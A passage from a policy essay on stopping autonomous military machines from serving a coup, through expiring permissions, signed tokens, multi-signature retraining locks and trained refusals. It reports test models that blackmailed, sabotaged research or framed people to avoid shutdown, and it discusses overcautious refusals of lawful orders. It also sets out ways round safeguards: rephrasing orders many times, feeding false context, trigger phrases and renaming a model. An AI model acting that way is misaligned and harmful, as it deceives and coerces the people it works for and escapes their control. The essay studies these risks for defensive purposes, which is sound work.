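Now suppose that each review passes a stale permission with probability r. The chance that it survives the first review is r, the chance that it survives the first two is r², and so on. The expected number of extra reviews is r + r² + r³ + …, which adds up to r/(1 − r), and each one adds T days:

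average stale time = T/2 + T × r/(1 − r)

If reviews are monthly and pass nine in ten stale permissions, T is 30 days and r is 0.9. A stale permission then survives nine reviews on average, so it stays stale for 15 + 270 = 285 days. The table gives other cases.

| Reviews every | Share of stale permissions that each review passes | Average stale time |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | None | 183 days |
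| 30 days | None | 15 days |
| 30 days | 50% | 45 days |
| 30 days | 90% | 285 days |
| 7 days | 90% | 67 days |
| 7 days | 98% | 347 days |
| 365 days | 90% | About 9½ years |

More frequent review helps if its quality holds. Moving from monthly to weekly cuts the 285 days to 67, at more than four times the work. But if the extra work makes reviewers careless and they start approving 98% of stale permissions, those permissions last longer than under monthly review. Reviewers who catch half of the stale permissions once a month end them sooner than reviewers who catch a tenth of them every week.

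The formula overstates the value of frequent review because it assumes each review is an independent chance to notice a problem. In practice, an official who missed the problem in March will probably miss it in April, especially if the form looks the same. Even daily reviews won't end an outdated permission if the reviewer never notices that kind of staleness. This is the best reason to value honest review over frequent review.

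### Who renews, and what ends the permission

The most useful change is to have someone other than the user of an authorization decide whether to renew it. The president both uses emergency powers and renews them, so the chance of renewal, r, is likely to be close to 1. The border fleet's commander could ask for another 30 days, but the panel that approved the order would have to grant them. He would have to show the panel what the drones had done with the permission, and the summit order would have lapsed at the first renewal where he had nothing to show.

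The voting rule matters as much as the choice of voters. Suppose two independent reviewers each miss nine stale permissions in ten. If either can end a permission, a stale one survives only when both miss it, which happens in 81% of reviews. Under monthly review, the average stale time then falls from 285 days with one reviewer to 143 with two. If both must agree to end it, a stale permission survives 99% of reviews and stays in force for about eight more years on average. Repealing a war authorization is closer to the second case, since both chambers must agree and the president can veto the result. But if either reviewer can end a permission, one frightened or partisan reviewer could withdraw a permission that the country still needs.

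An order can also name an event that ends it, such as the departure of the last delegation. The order can then end when circumstances change between reviews, much as Oktenli's rules withdraw permission to attack when a sensor fails. Someone other than the user must be able to observe the event. "Until relations normalize" does not meet this requirement because presidents decide whether it has happened, and for more than four decades they have found that it hasn't. The order should therefore also name a date and end at whichever comes first.

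A drafter also has to prevent an expired order from being replaced by an equivalent one, which is how the uranium emergency continued in substance. If the commander could let the summit order lapse and get a "visitor protection" order from a different panel, the expiry would have little effect. A central register could compare new orders with expired ones by place, task and force, and send any close match to the panel that let the old order lapse.

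Reviewers will still fall into a routine, but the government could measure how badly by mixing permissions it knows to be stale into the ones under review, without telling the reviewers which they are. If they renewed 18 of 20 stale permissions, r would be about 0.9, and the government could reduce the workload or change the reviewers. Without such a test, it couldn't tell a panel that renews everything out of habit from one that has received only good requests. Rotating reviewers would also help, since a newcomer is less likely to repeat a predecessor's mistake.

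### Permissions that expire inside the machine

The expiry date on a paper authorization has no effect unless someone enforces it. The Brennan Center notes that a separate Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018. One president had renewed it early, in January 2017, and the next did not issue his renewal until March 2018. His late notice continued an emergency that had already expired.

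A machine can enforce an expiry date itself with a short-lived token. An issuing office signs each token, a small digital message that names the machine, the permitted task and the time the permission ends. The machine checks the signature and its own clock before it acts. To withdraw permission, the office stops issuing tokens. It does not have to reach the machine, so jamming the radio cannot extend an old permission. The clock must never run backwards, or someone could keep a token valid by feeding the machine a false time.

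Tokens do not replace review. If each of the 500 border drones needed a new token every hour, the office would issue 12,000 a day, and software would have to do it automatically for as long as the underlying order stood. The drones would then keep receiving new tokens under an outdated summit order. The delay between a decision to withdraw authorization and its effect averages half the token's lifetime, so a one-hour token adds 30 minutes and a three-day token adds 36 hours. Both delays are small beside 285 days of careless renewal, but the difference between them would matter greatly in a coup that could be over in one night.

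Whoever controls the issuing office can keep a force running or shut it down. Signing keys therefore need to be divided among several people, like the keys for rules of engagement, and the legislature's guard needs an issuer that the executive cannot seize or switch off.

### What the force does when time runs out

The strongest objection to expiring permissions is that they can disarm a force in battle. An enemy that cuts a unit's link can simply wait for its permission to run out. A clerk who renews permissions late could disarm the unit by accident, as the 2018 lapse suggests. Three-day tokens would last through a two-day outage, but they would also let a disloyal unit operate for up to three days after its permission was withdrawn.

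Commanders could reduce this problem by loading tokens in advance. A unit that expects a week of jamming could carry seven, each valid for one day and only inside the combat zone. The government would lose quick control over the unit for that week, but the tokens would not work if the unit marched on the capital. Commanders could also stagger the tokens' expiry times across the force so that its units would not all lose permission at once.

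The damage also depends on what a machine does without a token. A locked warhead can safely do nothing in its silo, but an armed robot may be partway through a task. The table compares two simple rules.

| Where the machine is when its permission ends | Rule: halt on the spot | Rule: return to base |
|---|---|---|
| On an empty stretch of the border strip | Harmless, but somebody has to collect it | Harmless |
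| Directing traffic around a crash at night | Becomes another obstacle on the road | Leaves drivers without a warning |
| Holding a position under enemy fire | The enemy can capture it | Opens a gap in the line |
| Blocking the legislature's gate for a plotter | The gate stays blocked | The gate opens |
| Guarding the legislature against a plotter | An obstacle that cannot resist | The legislature loses its guard |

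Halting when an authorization expires is easy to build and test because it requires no judgment from the machine. But sixty vehicles that stop outside a parliament still surround it, so halting can complete a coup that the expiry was meant to prevent. Returning to base is better near the capital, unless the plotter controls the base. At the front, a narrower task would be safer than either rule, such as holding the position and shooting down incoming missiles and drones without advancing.

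A machine's fallback task needs its own permission, which cannot expire because the machine uses it when its other permissions have expired. This makes it the longest-lasting standing authorization in the system. Commanders will have good reasons to widen it after every battle in which it proved too narrow, and a plotter would ask for only a small change, from "return to base" to "hold your position". The approvers should have to sign any change to this permission, and they should review it even if nobody asks them to.

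## When approval is coarse, the system's own dispositions do the constraining

A permission that expires on time still leaves choices open while it lasts, and a broad permission leaves many. Ten border drones operating under one signed order make about 200 decisions a day. Whatever determines those decisions therefore limits the operation more than the signatures do.

When soldiers made these choices, conscience, training and fear of prosecution restrained them. Many South Korean soldiers did as little as they could at the National Assembly, although they had no orders to hold back. A machine doesn't fear prison, so its conduct depends on its disposition, meaning how it tends to act and what it refuses to do when no specific instruction covers the situation. Developers create dispositions mainly through training, so a government that approves only broad missions leaves much of the control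 over its forces to whoever trains the machines.

The table shows how machines with four different dispositions might treat a legislator at the door under an order to secure the legislature until 6 a.m. with 150 machines and no firearms. The columns apply this order to different situations. In Washington in January 2021, the legislature needed a rescue. In Seoul, the cordon was meant to prevent a vote. In the last column, a commander has invented a bomb threat.

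| Disposition | Washington | Seoul | Invented bomb threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the commander | Lets the legislator in | Keeps the legislator out | Keeps the legislator out |
| Follow the law | Lets the legislator in | Depends on whether the machine accepts the decree as valid | Keeps the legislator out unless it doubts the threat |
| Refuse to help anyone seize power | Lets the legislator in | Lets the legislator in if it recognizes the purpose | Probably keeps the legislator out |
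| Never keep a legislator out without the speaker's consent | Lets the legislator in | Lets the legislator in | Lets the legislator in unless the speaker agrees |

The approvers would have signed the same words in all twelve cases. The last disposition does best because it needs almost no judgment. But it is a rule of engagement built into the machine, and it protects only the people its drafters listed. The two middle dispositions could protect anyone, as long as the machine recognizes what is happening.

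### Rules against helping to seize power

Developers of large AI models write documents, often called model specifications, that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in January 2026. It compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should likewise "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself makes the request. The California Law Review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* finds this passage the most striking in the document because it encourages Claude to refuse rather than merely allowing it to.

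Like Davidson and colleagues, Askell and colleagues fear that AI could do the work of people who would have refused to help a usurper, so they ask Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands a usurper needs. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the people gaining it are using fair methods and acting openly, and whether courts, elections or the press can still check their power. A separate rule, which no instruction can override, forbids helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its armed forces or its economy.

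These absolute rules restrict what Claude does and don't require it to stop other people. A drone with the same disposition would refuse to block the legislature's gate but would not remove others who were blocking it. That would suit a plotter who has a few secretly loyal machines and only needs the rest to stand aside.

The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but national security agencies have used a separate family called Claude Gov. So the published rules don't settle how a military model would behave.

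### Machines that follow the law

In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates their proposal that developers should design advanced AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the people the agents work for. O'Keefe and colleagues start from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. An employee who breaks the law for an employer remains responsible for it, so the employer can't profit from a crime just by having someone else commit it. That safeguard disappears if the employer can use a machine that follows every instruction and can't be punished by a court.

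Forethought wants lawmakers to consider such a duty for government AI. It points out that reliable obedience to users is not enough, since a perfectly obedient system would be catastrophic in the hands of someone staging a coup. As a more modest alternative, it proposes a rule that government systems must not help undermine the constitutional order. Forethought also wants developers to test models for lawfulness and resistance to manipulation, because it thinks current methods of measuring these qualities are inadequate.

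Nobody has yet settled which laws the machines should follow, how they should decide whether an action would probably break one, or where the duty should apply. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on human concepts such as intent, and that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful at a machine's speed and scale. A police officer who notices a politician's car at a junction does nothing wrong. If 500 drones record every junction that every politician passes, each observation may be just as lawful, but together they will show a plotter where to send his arrest teams.

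The legal pretexts that Davidson and colleagues expect leaders to craft with AI are a worse problem. Yoon Suk Yeol's commanders had a written decree. Almost two years later, with all the evidence available, a South Korean court still thought that one officer could have believed his orders were lawful. A law-following drone at the Assembly's gate would have had to judge whether its orders were lawful within seconds, with only the decree to go on.

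Developers could make the machine cautious in these cases. It might treat any order to act against a legislature, court or election office as unlawful until it receives a court's signed finding that the order is lawful. The plotter would then have to persuade a judge, because the machine would not accept legal arguments from him.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most public dispute over who sets such limits began over Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a policy that allowed much more than Anthropic's commercial terms, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions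 but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude could not yet reliably carry out autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that the department's other suppliers would never hold a veto over it. He thought the law, not a company's terms of service, should limit the armed forces.

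Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either prohibition. This would have been a two-key arrangement with the supplier holding the second key. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

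On 27 February 2026 Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed:

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the department remained free to choose another supplier.
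- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reported for the defence news site DefenseScoop that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to hear it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of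 War* still listed the case as ongoing that month.

The two prohibitions were promises in a contract, and nothing in the model enforced them. Anthropic had no technical way to stop a forbidden use and could not see what the department asked Claude to do. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of whether a military model would refuse an order, but it does suggest how much a single supplier can achieve by holding out. Michael told reporters that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

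### How well training holds

Even if every supplier agreed to train models to refuse to help with coups, the training might not work. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study Anthropic published in May 2026, examines how one kind of bad behaviour responds to training. Earlier models had sometimes taken drastic steps in invented dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The amounts below are in tokens, the word fragments that language models read.

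| Extra training | Amount | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of refusing in dilemmas much like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

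Showing the model thousands of correct refusals had little effect, but adding reasons helped much more. The advice examples worked best for their size, even though the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Quality was crucial, and the rate went back up to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

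Training a model on dilemmas that resembled the tests reduced its misbehaviour on those tests but not in separate audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly this way, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than later models with broader training.

Kutasov and colleagues also traced the original problem to a gap between training and use. Nearly all earlier safety training consisted of conversations, which was enough while people mainly used the models for chatting, but the training did not carry over when the models began to use tools and act for themselves. Moving from software tools to armoured vehicles is a larger step, and nobody has published a comparable test of it.

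The model misbehaved much less when the researchers added descriptions of tools to its training conversations, even though the tools were no help with the users' requests. Still, the researchers conclude that examples of good behaviour are often not enough, and that teaching the model the principles as well seems to work best.

All these results come from Claude models, and the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its successors shows how much even one developer's models can vary. The Pentagon's replacements for Claude include models from OpenAI and from xAI, the developer of Grok, and some are versions tuned for government. Experiments on Claude can't show how these replacements would behave.

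### What these tests leave out

None of these tests put a model in charge of a weapon. They measured whether models do things their users don't want, such as blackmailing people or sabotaging research, but a fleet that surrounds a parliament may be doing exactly what its commander wants. A model could avoid misbehaving in all three tests and still carry out a usurper's orders. The relevant test would give the model hundreds of realistic orders, some of them steps in a coup, and count how many bad orders it obeyed and how many good ones it refused.

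The tests also did not include an opponent who controls what the model sees. A general who wants his machines to hold a cordon can tell them that the building is on fire and show them a video of smoke. False information can prevent a refusal that depends on understanding the situation, and in an army most information about the situation comes from the chain of command.

The same average compliance rate also creates a different risk with machines than with people. If a plotter asks sixty officers to join him and each has a 3% chance of agreeing, he can expect about two recruits. If he sends one order to sixty machines that run the same model, they will mostly respond alike, so at a 3% rate he has roughly a 3% chance of getting all sixty.

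He can also try again. If each new wording of the order had an independent 3% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 50% after 23 attempts and 95% after 100. Real attempts would be less independent, since a model that sees through one pretext will probably see through a similar one. But an officer can report a treasonable request after the first attempt, whereas the plotter can fail a hundred times with a copy of the model in a simulator without anyone outside the plot noticing. Forethought proposes that governments log all their use of AI. To reveal these attempts, the log would have to cover test copies as well as the machines on patrol.

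### Who should write the limits

If dispositions are the main constraint on a system, the people who write them hold a great deal of power, and nobody elected them. Hegseth made this objection when he said that unelected technology executives would not determine the future of the armed forces. Thayer (2026) makes it more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer argues that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The objection also applies to models not intended for war. Rozenshtein (2026) observes in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* that Claude's constitution makes Anthropic's own "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority.

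If the company's limits were removed and the model would do anything lawful, someone would still have to decide what is lawful. In practice that would be the department's lawyers, who answer to the president. This may be acceptable for most missions, but in a self-coup the president's own staff would interpret the only remaining limit.

It would be better for a legislature to write the few rules that matter most and let suppliers compete on everything else. Forethought suggests working out the desired behaviour for many difficult cases and seeking broad public support for a minimal set of constraints. American lawmakers could attach these constraints to the annual defence bill. That would answer the objection about unelected developers, but it would not guarantee good rules, because a president with a loyal majority could have them rewritten.

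### Lawful orders that a machine refuses

Commanders have good reason to fear a machine that refuses an order it should follow. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. Michael and his colleagues later cited the episode against Anthropic, though Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome.

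At a hearing in May 2026, Katsas said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and his colleague Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon had at first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but the company could not reach a model once the department had deployed it. The judges' concern applies even without sabotage by the supplier, since a model's own training can lead it to refuse, possibly at the worst moment.

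Wrong refusals become a more serious problem as the machine judges more orders. Suppose each border drone checks the legality of everything it does and wrongly refuses one lawful action in a thousand. If the fleet makes 10,000 decisions a day, it would produce ten wrong refusals a day, or 3,650 a year, probably in a year with no attempted coup. Its commander would ask for a more obedient model, and most people would agree with him.

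Suppose the drones make this judgment only about orders that send armed machines to a legislature, a court, a broadcaster or an election office. There might be 100 such orders a year. Even if the drones wrongly refused 5% of them, a duty judge could review all five mistakes. A narrow duty to refuse can therefore tolerate an error rate fifty times higher than a general one can. The drawback is that a wrong refusal might block help in an emergency at one of these places. If the drones refuse to come to the legislature's aid, the speaker should be able to overrule them.

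The machine could also refuse one task and continue with the rest instead of shutting down, which would meet much of Katsas's concern.

### Retraining as an act that needs several keys

The most serious objection is that a commander whose machines refuse him can replace or retrain them. The Pentagon needed about six months to move most of its classified work away from Claude, and it had no need for secrecy. Retraining may be quicker. Kutasov and colleagues substantially changed a model's behaviour with 3 million tokens of examples, roughly the length of twenty or thirty novels, and their results give no reason to think that making a model worse would take more.

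The machine itself is a poor defence against this. Under its constitution, Claude may refuse to take part in something wrong, but it should not lie, commit sabotage or resist when its overseers retrain it or shut it down. Anthropic's reason is that training may have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing, and people must be able to correct them. A drone with these dispositions could refuse a plotter's order, accept retraining by his engineers and then obey. Developers could teach it to resist retraining by people it considers illegitimate, but a machine with mistaken values would then resist its lawful owners too. A lock outside the machine avoids this choice because the machine can accept any retraining while the lock prevents any one person from ordering it.

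Replacing a deployed model meets all five conditions for a workable lock. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a deployed Claude model can't change by itself, and the supplier can't update it like ordinary software but has to train a complete replacement. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each replacement before the Pentagon uses it. Replacements are therefore rare, and software can recognize one because the file's hash changes. The old model keeps working while people decide and stays in place if nobody answers, and refusing a replacement does little harm on an ordinary day.

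The existing test is a checkpoint of this kind, but the people who run it work for the defense secretary or under contract to the department. A government worried about self-coups could also require a judge and an opposition legislator to sign each model, as with the rules of engagement, and the machines would reject any model without those signatures.

The approvers would struggle to know what they were approving, since nobody can read a model's dispositions in its file. They could compare the old and new models on the same staged orders. If the old one had refused 97 of 100 steps in a coup and the new one refused 60, they would know to ask why. The staged orders would have to stay secret and differ greatly from anything in the training data, because the Anthropic experiments show how easily training on similar cases can produce a good score without changing behavior much elsewhere. Even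 then, a model might behave well until it received a particular phrase. The Pentagon told the court that it feared a "poisoned" update from Anthropic, but an update from the ministry's own engineers could be poisoned too.

A model's behavior can also change without any change to its file. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A plotter might therefore get a more obedient fleet by renaming the model and rewriting its standing instructions. The lock should cover the model file, these instructions, and the list of tools the model can use. The daily mission order would have to stay outside the lock so that approvers don't go back to signing everything, which would leave some room for manipulation.

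A lock that requires several signatures to change a machine's software works less well for two kinds of change. A machine that keeps learning from experience changes continuously, so there is no single replacement for anyone to approve, and lawmakers might have to forbid such learning in armed machines used inside the country. And an army at war needs new software every few weeks to recognize new enemy drones or cope with new jamming. Engineers could separate the part that recognizes objects, which changes often, from the part that decides whether to obey an order, which would change only with several signatures. This works only if the parts are separate, and in a single large model they may not be.

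Locking dispositions also locks in mistakes. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi argues that it is obviously too early for Anthropic to make its constitution hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft and circumstances will change quickly. The argument is stronger for weapons, where a bad disposition could kill people while a panel deliberates. One approver could therefore be allowed to reissue the last approved version under a new number. A plotter would gain from this only if the previous version was more obedient than the current one, so when the approvers replace a model because it was too obedient, they should also permanently bar it from being reissued.
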